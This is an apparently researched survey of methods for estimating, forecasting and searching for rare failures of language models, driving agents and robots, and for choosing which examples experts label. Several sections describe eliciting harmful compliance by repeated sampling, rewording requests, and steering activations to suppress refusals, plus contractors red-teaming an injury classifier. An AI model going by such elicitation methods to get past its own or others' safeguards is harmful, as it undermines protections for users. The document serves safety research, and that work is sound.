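A language model's failure can be rare because few prompts trigger it, or because the model seldom produces it on a given prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the first case at the Alignment Research Center. They tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a model output a particular token, using one- to four-layer transformers that always output their most likely next token. They chose tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured with about 4 billion runs. Each method was allowed only about 65,000 runs.

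Two of the methods use importance sampling. They use the model's gradients to find changes to the input that make the target token more likely. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each of n recorded activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them into n² artificial activations. It then counts how many of these would produce the token, so it doesn't need to find an input that does. Importance sampling was the most accurate, but both approaches beat random sampling.

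The Alignment Research Center is interested in the second approach because some failures may be too rare for any search to find. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is easy to calculate even though no search would find an example. The two approaches also lead to different kinds of training. Importance sampling finds failing inputs, which a developer can use for ordinary adversarial training. With an estimate based on activations, the developer could instead train the model to lower the estimate, without any failing inputs. Wu and Hilton proposed this but did not test it.

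Wu and Hilton's ranking of the methods now looks less secure. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and tokens and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu also developed a method that works through a series of thresholds. If 10% of the activations that pass each threshold also pass the next, starting with 10% at the first, eight thresholds reach a probability of 10⁻⁸. This method was generally the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate.

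Calculation without sampling has also worked in a simpler setting. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) tracked the statistics of activations through networks with random weights. For events too rare to expect in the available samples, this gave better estimates than any sampling method tested. Much work remains before this could be done for a trained language model.

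### Rare answers to a single prompt

Models that seem safe often have the second kind of rare failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of them. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74.0%.

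To estimate such rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made a weakened copy of each model by adding a vector to its activations that makes refusals less likely. They sampled answers from the copy and weighted each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. Uesato and colleagues also got failures from a weaker relative of the main model, but they used it to rank inputs, while Angell and colleagues used it to find rare answers.

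These estimates could give a failure predictor better targets. Without them, a prompt with 500 harmless answers would have a target of zero, whether its true failure rate was 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁹. But the targets may be hard to learn. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated failure rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 28%. Ordinary sampling broadly confirmed that the riskiest rewordings quickly produced harmful answers, but 10,000 samples are far too few to check the lowest estimates. A predictor that gives similar scores to similar prompts would miss such differences.

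Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events. They retrained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, using a smooth substitute for the event that requires no examples of it. They had also considered training a scorer to guide the search, but an event with probability μ appears only about once in 1/μ runs, so the scorer would have had almost nothing to learn from. For events that consist of particular tokens appearing in the output, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the retraining method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting the training itself. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, a small model, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. It is also much easier to write a smooth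 substitute for the appearance of a word than for a subtle kind of harm.

Both methods aim at one definition of failure, which is a problem if the definition later changes. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model instead. Liu and colleagues paused generation at intervals, grouped the partial answers by their activations or by a harm score, and gave each group about the same number of continuations. This sampled rare groups more often than they would naturally occur, so they weighted the results to correct for it. When they lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic and reused the old samples, their better versions were off by 1% to 2%. Angell and colleagues' method was off by 58%, because its samples came mostly from stories that met the stricter definition.

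This flexibility comes with a smaller gain. For a toxic story with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, the best version was only about twice as efficient as random sampling. Grouping by the harm score alone did worse than random sampling, but grouping by activations first and the harm score later did better. This suggests that activations can carry information about a rare failure before the text shows any sign of it.

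*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) distinguishes estimating how often rare events happen from exploring what they look like. Targeted training depends more on exploration, because the developer needs varied examples to train on. Dorman and Gillman's sampler does both, but when Yang and colleagues tested it, it found no events with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

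### Forecasting from a small sample

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst prompt in a large deployment will be, having tested only a few hundred. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for this at Anthropic. For each test prompt they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score,

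ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent's magnitude shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

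Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that asked Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, because that takes a single pass through the model, whereas measuring harmful answers in general requires many samples.

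The forecast can help a developer decide where to look for bad prompts, though it does not identify them. Jones and colleagues used it to choose between two models for writing test prompts, one cheap and one better but more expensive. The forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, it was right 79% of the time.

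The method assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts, but its forecasts may be wrong even when they do. If one prompt in 100 million is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found this sort of error with real user prompts marked as toxic, where the method underestimated the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word for all eleven models they tested. A better forecasting method might not help, because common inputs may contain little information about rare ones. Predictors that learn from weaker agents have the same limit.

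Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the main model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split the training inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, used the test set to make a forecast for the deployment, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. To stop the model from becoming predictable by becoming worse, they allowed only changes that would lower an input's risk score. In a game where a language model has to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs about 60-fold. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk. The training signal came mostly from the riskiest inputs, as in targeted training, but they measured every input's risk directly, so their result doesn't show whether a predictor's estimates would have been accurate enough to use instead.

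## Searching for inputs with high predicted failure

The failure predictors described so far mostly scored inputs that had already been collected. A developer can also search for inputs that score high, either by generating many candidates and keeping the highest-scoring ones, or by changing one input step by step to raise its score. Searching can uncover failures too rare to appear in any collection of ordinary inputs, although some failures may be impossible to construct this way. It also makes the predictor's mistakes matter more, because a harmless input with a wrongly high score looks just like a real failure.

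### Why high scores mislead

Suppose a developer scores 10,000 candidates, 10 of which are real failures. The predictor scores all 10 above 0.9, but it also scores 100 harmless candidates above 0.9. Only 10 of the 110 high-scoring candidates, or 9%, are real failures, even though the predictor missed none and was wrong about only 1% of the harmless ones.

Scoring a million candidates of the same kind would leave the share of real failures in the top group at 9%, with 1,000 failures and 10,000 false alarms. The share falls when the search reaches inputs unlike those the predictor learned from. Suppose the search adds 10,000 such inputs to the original candidates, none of them failures, and the predictor gives a tenth of them a high score. The top group then grows from 110 inputs to 1,110, of which 10, or 0.9%, are real failures.

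Taking only the very highest scores may not help. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for better wing designs, explains why by writing each score as

s = y + ε

where y is the true value and ε is the predictor's error. A high s can come from a high y or a high ε, so choosing the highest s also selects for large errors. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The gap between score and truth grows with the number of candidates and with the spread of the errors.

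A longer search can still be worthwhile because it can find a worse failure, even if the score overstates that failure's severity by more. Suppose each candidate's score is its true severity plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then has an average score of 3.5 and an average true severity of 1.8. For the highest-scoring of 10,000, the averages are 5.4 and 2.7.

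Searching more candidates can find a less severe failure if the prediction errors are much larger on some inputs than on others. Suppose one candidate in 100 is unusual, and the errors on unusual candidates are four times as large. The top scorer among 100 candidates then has a true severity of about 1.5. The top scorer among 10,000 is nearly always an unusual candidate, and its true severity is only about 0.6. In *WingBench*, errors were largest on designs far from the training data, and optimisation moves towards those designs.

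*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured a similar rise and fall for language models. As the search for answers with a high predicted reward became stronger, their true reward first rose and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much search a reward model can support if it has learned from M comparisons between answers. They measure the strength of the search by K, which for picking the best of N answers is

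K = log N − (N − 1)/N

or about 8.2 for N = 10,000. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they prove that the average gain is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm on the right, only more data can raise this limit, and it does so slowly. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain rose roughly in a straight line with √log M, which is only 40% larger at the top of that range than at the bottom. Aouad and colleagues studied searches over answers rather than inputs, but a predictor that has learned from a few dozen failures probably can't support much search either.

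### Restricting and checking the search

The simplest way to avoid unrealistic inputs is to draw candidates from a realistic source and test the one in each batch with the highest predicted chance of failure, as Uesato and colleagues did with starting poses for their humanoid. However, this search is unlikely to find a failure that the source would produce only once in a billion draws.

A search that alters inputs can go further if it includes a penalty for unrealistic ones. It maximises

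J(x) + λ log p(x)

where J is the score, p(x) is how likely a generative model considers the input, and λ sets the weight of realism. Suppose one input has a score of 0.99 and a probability of 10⁻¹², and another has a score of 0.90 and a probability of 10⁻⁴. With λ = 0 the search prefers the first. With λ = 0.01 the totals are 0.71 and 0.81, so it prefers the second.

With either safeguard, a judge still needs to check the results before the main model trains on them. In the 9% example, even the 100 false alarms are useful once the judge has checked them, because they are labelled examples of the predictor's worst mistakes. *Online Surrogate Repair* (2026) uses this idea by periodically labelling some of the search's own proposals with an accurate but expensive test, then updating the predictor with the results. The paper notes that a predictor with a low average error can still give some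 inputs falsely high scores, and that a search will find those inputs.

In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for situations in which a parking agent, a simulated humanoid and a simulated car would fail. Their predictor predicts how an episode would unfold and estimates whether it would end in failure. They ran the most promising situations in the real simulator and counted only failures that were not already known. With the same number of simulator runs, the best version of their method found 29%, 22% and 79% more new failures in the parking, humanoid and car tasks than the best version using an earlier predictor.

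They also found that old failure records did not reliably show where the finished agent would fail. When they re-ran thousands of recorded parking situations with that agent, the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. The agent could now handle roughly 60% of the situations recorded as failures.

### Searching for behaviour to label

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, used search to improve the predictor itself. Their method, ReQueST, trains a reward model to classify each step of an agent's behaviour as good, neutral or unsafe, and converts the result into a reward, so low predicted reward is a form of predicted failure. ReQueST learns a generative model of the environment and uses it to generate hypothetical behaviour for a person to label, so the agent doesn't have to carry out the dangerous behaviour. However, the random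 exploration used to learn the environment could be unsafe.

The search has four objectives, and ReQueST generates a separate set of examples for each. To measure uncertainty, it trains four copies of the reward model and looks for behaviour on which they disagree. The table shows the results when Reddy and colleagues left out one objective at a time.

| Objective | Purpose | Effect of leaving it out |
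|---|---|---|
| High uncertainty | Get labels likely to change the reward model | Worse results for digits and navigation |
| High predicted reward | Find bad behaviour that the model mistakes for good | No harm in navigation |
| Low predicted reward | Collect more examples of unsafe behaviour | Largest loss in car racing, no harm in navigation |
| Novelty | Cover behaviour unlike earlier examples | Worse results for digits at first, better later; no harm in navigation |

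The three test environments were handwritten digits, a flat map and a car racing video game. The initial labelled digits were only 5 to 9, while the test used only 0 to 4. The two reward objectives did not apply to the digits because the task was image classification. On the map, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. In car racing, training and test conditions were the same. In all three environments, programs that knew the correct labels stood in for people.

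In the map task, ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents whose reward models were trained only on behaviour in the training environment failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues had designed this task so that ordinary behaviour would rarely reach the trap. In the digit task, ReQueST also had access to images that the comparison methods lacked, because its generative model had been trained on all ten digits.

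Comparing ReQueST with random sampling from the same generative model is a fairer test of the search. ReQueST did much better than random sampling in car racing and learned faster in the other two tasks. But when Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and map models under the same conditions as in training, ReQueST did no better than learning from real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. Searching for unusual behaviour seems to help most when ordinary data contain few examples of situations that matter in use, such as a car leaving the road.

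The best weight on realism also differed by task. Car racing worked best when the invented behaviour had to follow the game's learned dynamics, partly because people would find unrealistic scenes hard to judge. The digits worked best with a moderate penalty for unrealistic inputs, and the map needed no penalty.

On the map, the high-reward search found an error in the reward model, although leaving the search out did no harm. Its first examples were in a far corner. The training data included good positions up and to the right of the start, and the reward model wrongly predicted even higher reward further in that direction. Labels for those examples corrected the error. A search for low predicted reward would have missed it, because the reward model predicted high reward there.

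In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with real people. Their agent had to collect apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the environment model. One contractor rated 500 random clips generated by this model, then spent two hours rating 200 more that the search had chosen for high or low predicted reward.

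Developing this agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training one by ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of the falls that did occur were mistakes by the contractors. Rahtz and colleagues compared their agent with four others, but none used ReQueST without the search, so the comparison doesn't show how much the 200 chosen clips contributed.

### Helping people find missed failures

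In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to improve a classifier that screened a language model's continuations of stories. The classifier was meant to block any continuation in which someone gets hurt, and it failed when it let an injury through. Testers therefore looked for text that described an injury but received a low injury score.

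The researchers trained the first classifier on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts. They then added examples from three rounds of search: text that contractors wrote by hand, automatic rewordings of that text, and text that contractors wrote with a tool. The tool showed them which parts of a text most affected the classifier's score and suggested changes. People checked whether the results described injuries.

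The table gives the average time contractors needed to find a new failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Training on the failures roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find another one, with or without the tool. It made no measurable difference on ordinary story text, where the classifiers from before and after this training each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, at a threshold so strict that they also blocked about a quarter of harmless text. The test was too small to detect an improvement because the original classifier had missed only two injuries.

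Redwood Research later judged its first announcement of these results too positive. Its retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), reports that one researcher found a blatant injury that the final classifier let through in only about 40 minutes of searching. It also suggests that much of the apparent gain may have come from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. Many contractors reused a few simple tactics, and the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool.

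Most of the examples were also borderline, such as an indirect hint that someone had died the day before. The instructions encouraged this by telling contractors to lower the score as far as possible while keeping an injury in the text. Any search that combines a score with a yes-or-no judge can move towards cases that the judge only just accepts, where its judgments are least reliable and the failures least serious. Redwood Research proposes rewarding testers for severity instead, and retraining after many small batches.

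People were hard to replace in this search. Ziegler told interviewer Daniel Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that automatic edits could lower the score, but a person still had to confirm that the text described an injury. A model that could confirm this reliably would itself have made a better classifier. Ziegler also doubted that a second model with the same starting knowledge could reliably produce failures without new labels. A second model could still suggest which examples people should label, and the team did get more out of its labels by labelling texts on which several classifiers disagreed.

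### Training on generated traffic scenarios

Dangerous situations make up less than 0.03% of real driving time, according to a figure cited by Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*. They generated such situations for two driving models that plan a car's path from camera images. Creating realistic video of one scene took 1.4 hours of GPU time, so they could not search with video. They copied the part of each model that plans the path and connected it to a small network that takes the vehicles' positions as input. This stand-in predicts what the driving model will do, and the search adjusts another vehicle's steering and acceleration to cause a collision.

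The search tended to find the same collision repeatedly, so Seyam and colleagues divided the possible collisions into 25 types by angle and timing and searched for each type. They discarded the 15% of attacks that the car could not have escaped, because there was no correct response to learn. For each driving model, they made videos of 50 scenes and trained that model on the videos and on ordinary driving.

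In simulated tests, the collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for one model, SparseDrive, and from 37.5% to 19.2% for the other, DiffusionDrive. Performance in ordinary driving stayed largely the same. When DiffusionDrive trained on the scenes made for SparseDrive, its collision rate fell by only 6.7 percentage points, compared with 18.3 when it trained on scenes made for it. Much of the benefit for DiffusionDrive therefore came from training on scenes that targeted its own weaknesses, rather than on dangerous scenes in general.

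*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) looked more closely at the effect on ordinary driving. Formal rules guided the search instead of a failure predictor, so the study tests the training but not the prediction. The rules describe an attack, such as a car cutting in or braking sharply, and require that the driver can avoid it. The program changes a scene as little as possible to satisfy the rules, then checks the result. In the main comparison, 203 of the 204 scenarios that passed this check also passed independent tests.

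Zeng and colleagues added generated scenarios to the training data of Diffusion Planner, a model that plans a car's path from the movements of nearby vehicles. These scenarios made up one ninth of the training samples. In the table, a failure is a collision that was the planner's fault or a departure from the road. The harmless versions are the test scenes before the program added an attack. The last column compares the distance driven in these harmless versions with the distance driven by the planner trained without added scenarios. The difference is in percentage points of the distance the recorded driver covered.

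| Added training scenes | Failures in dangerous scenes | Failures in harmless versions | Change in distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 5.4% | |
| Scenes without the attacks | 40.5% | 4.9% | +1.3 |
| Scenes with attacks | 34.0% | 3.3% | −1.1 |
| With attacks, 1.5-second gap | 26.7% | 1.8% | −3.7 |
| With attacks, 1.5-second gap, harder braking | 24.2% | 1.8% | −4.2 |

The comparison with the first row is biased because the researchers chose test scenes in which the original planner or the one without added scenes had failed or nearly failed. The comparison with the second row is more informative. The same scenes made the planner worse without the attacks and better with them, a difference of 6.5 points.

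Changing the response that the planner learned to imitate reduced failures more than adding the attacks with their default response did. The fourth row uses almost the same attacks as the third, but the example driver keeps a gap of at least 1.5 seconds from the car ahead after the attack begins. This lowered the failure rate by another 7.3 points. Scenarios from a competing generator, with a similar gap, lowered it further, to 21.7%.

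Planners that learned to keep a longer gap also drove more slowly when there was no attack, so part of the improvement comes from general caution. On 60 recordings of ordinary driving, however, the failure rate did not change and the distance driven changed by no more than about one percentage point. *RiskStage* (2026), which trained three driving models on mixtures of original and generated scenes, also found that adding dangerous scenes can reduce collisions in the original scenes.

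## Asking an expert only where failure is predicted

It is usually easier to notice that a model has failed than to show it what it should have done. A passenger who can't drive can still tell that a car is drifting off the road. Even simple answers take a long time to collect in large numbers. Gleave and Irving (2022) calculated in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that 100,000 comparisons between two summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

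Flags can reduce this cost by identifying which inputs to ask an expert about. This has worked fairly well in driving and robotics. Results are mixed for language models that learn from human preferences, where asking about the comparisons a model is least certain about has often worked no better than choosing comparisons at random.

### Learning from an expert's corrections

Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert. In the simplest version, an expert drives while a camera records the road, and a network learns to predict the expert's steering from the images. A good driver rarely gets into difficulty, so after a small mistake the network's car reaches a position the expert never visited. The network has no examples to copy there, and its errors build up.

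DAgger, an algorithm by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, can train a driving network on the situations that its own mistakes lead to. The network drives while an expert supplies the correct action for every frame, then it retrains on all the data so far and drives again. However, the expert has to label even the many easy frames, and human experts steer worse when the car doesn't respond to them.

### SafeDAgger

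Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, added a failure predictor to DAgger and called the result SafeDAgger. The predictor, a small "safety" network, estimates whether the driving network's steering will differ too much from the expert's. Steering angles run from −1 to 1, and a frame counts as unsafe if

(network's angle − expert's angle)² > 0.0025

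which means a difference of more than 0.05. Zhang and Cho chose this threshold so that roughly a fifth of the initial training frames would be unsafe.

The safety network reads the activations of the driving network's last convolutional layer and passes them through two further layers. It learns from frames for which the expert's steering is known, including a separate set that the driving network never trained on. Once trained, it can score a new frame without asking the expert. Each round of SafeDAgger then has four steps:

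1. The driving network drives, and the expert takes over whenever the safety network flags a frame.
2. Only the flagged frames go into the new training data, with the expert's steering as the correct answer.
3. The driving network retrains on these frames and all the earlier data.
4. The safety network retrains too.

Zhang and Cho tested the method in TORCS, a car racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The expert was a program that knew the exact positions and speeds of the cars, which the driving network had to infer from camera images. Over three rounds, SafeDAgger added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 flagged frames. For comparison, ordinary DAgger collected up to 390,000 frames per round and trained on random selections of the same sizes. At the simulator's 30 frames per second, 30,000 frames are 17 minutes of expert steering, and labelling all 390,000 would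 take 3.6 hours.

Before any of these rounds, the driving network completed the test tracks perfectly as long as the safety network could hand control to the expert. The expert drove 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the driving network drove perfectly on its own in tests of up to three laps per track. The network trained with ordinary DAgger improved much more slowly. The expert's share of the driving also fell from round to round, and fell faster with SafeDAgger.

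Both methods trained on the same number of frames, so the difference must come from which frames they used. The flags may not explain all of it, because the two methods also collected frames from different situations. In SafeDAgger the expert's interventions kept the car on the road, whereas in ordinary DAgger the network drove alone. A cleaner comparison would have used random frames from SafeDAgger's own drives. Three laps on three tracks are also too few to reveal rare failures.

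Since the expert labels only flagged frames, the safety network can learn from its false alarms but not from deviations it missed while the driving network was in control. It may have missed quite a few, because the driving network was beyond the threshold on 22.3% of the initial training frames, yet the safety network handed over only 7% to 11% of the time on the test tracks. Those tracks may have been easier, and Zhang and Cho do not report the safety network's recall. Any deviations it missed did not stop the car from finishing its laps.

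A real driver also needs some warning before taking over. In one extra run, Zhang and Cho trained the safety network to predict deviations one second ahead, and the results were similar.

### Disagreement as the trigger

A small steering error beside a wall can be more dangerous than a large one on an empty road, so a single threshold on the learner's deviation from the expert will be too strict in some places and too loose in others. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer raised this objection in *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) and proposed a second trigger. They trained several networks to imitate the same expert and used the variance of their actions as a measure of "doubt". The learner may act only if its doubt and its deviation from the expert are both below their thresholds.

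Experts tend to stay away from danger, so the method assumes that unfamiliar situations are risky. As Menda and colleagues acknowledge, this assumption fails when the expert regularly has to pass close to danger. Disagreement among the networks also can't reveal a mistake they all share.

They first compared the two triggers on a simulated pendulum, letting the learner act in the same number of states under each. These states lay close to the training data when the trigger was doubt, but were scattered when it was deviation, because a poorly trained network sometimes agrees with the expert by chance, even in dangerous states. On a harder task with a simulated running robot, doubt produced better learners than deviation when both triggers reduced performance by the same amount while the learner and expert shared control. Using both triggers together improved performance under shared control.

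This doesn't show that disagreement is better than SafeDAgger's safety network, because Menda and colleagues measured the true deviation by consulting the expert at every step instead of predicting it. The expert also labelled every step whichever trigger was in use, so the experiments compare ways of deciding whether the expert or the learner should act, not ways of choosing which steps the expert should label.

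### One request per attempt

*RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested a way to ask for expert help more sparingly. Its main model was π0-FAST, a large model that controls a robot. A predictor called INSIGHT uses the model's uncertainty about its next movements to estimate when the model needs help. For five simulated tasks that the robot did poorly, Karli and Fitzgerald reset the simulator to moments INSIGHT had flagged and recorded an expert completing the task from there.

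Adding one demonstration per attempt, starting from the first flagged moment, raised the success rate over ten tasks from 59.8% to 72.4%. The same number of demonstrations recorded from the start of the same tasks raised it only to 60.2%. Recording a demonstration from every flagged moment gave 68.4%, which was not significantly different from 72.4%. This may be partly because a demonstration from the first flag continues to the end of the task and so covers many of the later difficulties.

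The 12-point advantage over ordinary demonstrations is good evidence that showing the robot how to recover from its own mistakes helps, but weaker evidence that the flags help. Karli and Fitzgerald did not test demonstrations from random moments in the robot's attempts, which might have helped too. They also report results for the best saved version of the model from each training run, which probably makes all the results look somewhat better than they would on fresh tests.

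All these gains required mixing the new demonstrations with the original training data. When the robot trained only on demonstrations from first flags, its overall success rate fell to 28.4%, and its success rate on the five tasks the demonstrations were meant to improve fell to 0.4%. These demonstrations start partway through a task, so the robot may have lost the ability to start one from the beginning. Training more gently on the new data alone avoided most of the damage but reached only 62.8%.

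### A reward model that gained nothing

A reward model for language learns from comparisons in which a person reads two answers and picks the better one. Gleave and Irving tested whether choosing the comparisons carefully could reduce the number of labels needed. Their reward model had 417 million parameters and learned to judge summaries of Reddit posts. People had already labelled 92,858 comparisons, but the model could be trained on only 4,096 of them. To choose each one, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one that seemed most informative.

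One study tested three ways of choosing which comparisons to have labeled. One took the comparison for which the model's prediction was closest to 50%. Another used an ensemble of reward models and took the comparison on which their predictions varied most. The last, Thompson sampling, picked a member of the ensemble at random and took the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward. None significantly outperformed random choice over five training runs. This was surprising because in 2017 Christiano and colleagues had found that choosing by ensemble disagreement saved labels in about three quarters of their simulated robot and Atari tasks.

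To test whether the ensemble's uncertainty tracked its errors, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a reward model trained on the full dataset. This gave them the true probability of each label, so they could measure each prediction's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for an ensemble of three. The highest correlation was 0.36, with 42 members.

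Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar and tended to make the same mistakes, because each one started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new final layer. They also suspect that the 50% rule failed because human labels are noisy and the rule favours comparisons on which people disagree. Ensemble disagreement should avoid this second problem, since it is meant to measure only reducible uncertainty.

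A correlation of 0.36 is weak but still useful. If disagreement and error both followed bell curves, the comparison with the most disagreement out of 16 would have an error about two-thirds of a standard deviation above average. Poor uncertainty estimates may therefore be only part of the explanation. A better choice of 4,096 labels also had little room to improve the result, because even after training on the full dataset, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with the human labels only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

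### Beating random choice in 2026

Several methods have since done better than random choice, but most of them don't simply choose the inputs where the model is least certain. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected answers to each prompt from 30 language models, used different rules to choose two answers, and had another language model judge which was better. They then trained a language model and a separate reward model on the comparisons from each rule. They trained the language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model.

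The table shows the gains over the untrained starting model in percentage points. The researchers estimate that differences of less than 0.8 points for the language model and 2 points for the reward model could be noise.

| Rule for choosing the two answers | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain which is better | +1.6 | +29.7 |
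| Highest against lowest reward, sampled from the predictions | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible difference in reward | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Always a large Qwen model against a small one | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair produced a worse language model than random choice did, and a reward model that was about as good. Choosing pairs with a large predicted difference in quality produced a much better language model and a somewhat better reward model. With these two rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons trained a better language model than 60,000 random ones. More than half of the language model's advantage over random choice came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, but the sampled-reward rule also beat random choice on the other three.

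The last row suggests that the language model gained mainly from clear contrasts rather than from accurate predictions. The rule in that row uses neither a predictor nor a judge, since it assumes the large model's answer is better. It worked very poorly for training a reward model, which seems to need more varied comparisons.

Selecting pairs by their predicted difference in quality doesn't always help either. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a method that selects the prompts with the most varied answers and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. They applied it to models with up to 7 billion parameters that generated their own answers during DPO training. With GPT-5 as the judge, a model trained on random pairs won 54.7% of comparisons against its starting version. A model trained on the selected pairs won 49.0%, so the selection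 removed the benefit of training. Each cycle of selection and training also took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random selection.

The method predicts rewards from how far training has moved the model from its starting version. At the beginning the two versions are identical, so the predicted differences in reward are zero and can't guide the choice. The candidate answers also come from one model instead of 30, so they probably differ less in quality. Either of these could explain why selecting for large predicted differences helped Melikidze and colleagues but not Oh and colleagues.

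Some training runs by Oh and colleagues collapsed, with the model losing much of its general ability. There is little evidence that careful selection makes this less likely. Selection seemed to help in one setting with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, where average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points with random pairs but stayed the same with selected ones. In another setting, a Llama model lost 9.4 points with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. Each average covers only three runs, so one collapsed run can dominate it.

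### Uncertain pairs for the reward model, clear ones for the language model

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, makes the best case for using uncertainty to choose what to ask. It trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model while continually updating its reward model. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 answers. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicted which answer in each pair people would prefer, and the algorithm asked about the pair on which the predictions varied most. When the prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative, the ensemble favoured comparing "positive" with "Neutral", because comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would have taught it almost nothing.

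With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched a standard one that used 200,000. But the standard method collected all its comparisons from the original language model, while the new one kept updating the model as it went. The fairer baseline also updates continually but picks pairs at random. The ensemble's choices did better than this baseline too, but the tenfold figure does not measure by how much. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than people, judged the comparisons. The paper's larger claim of a 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation to a million comparisons.

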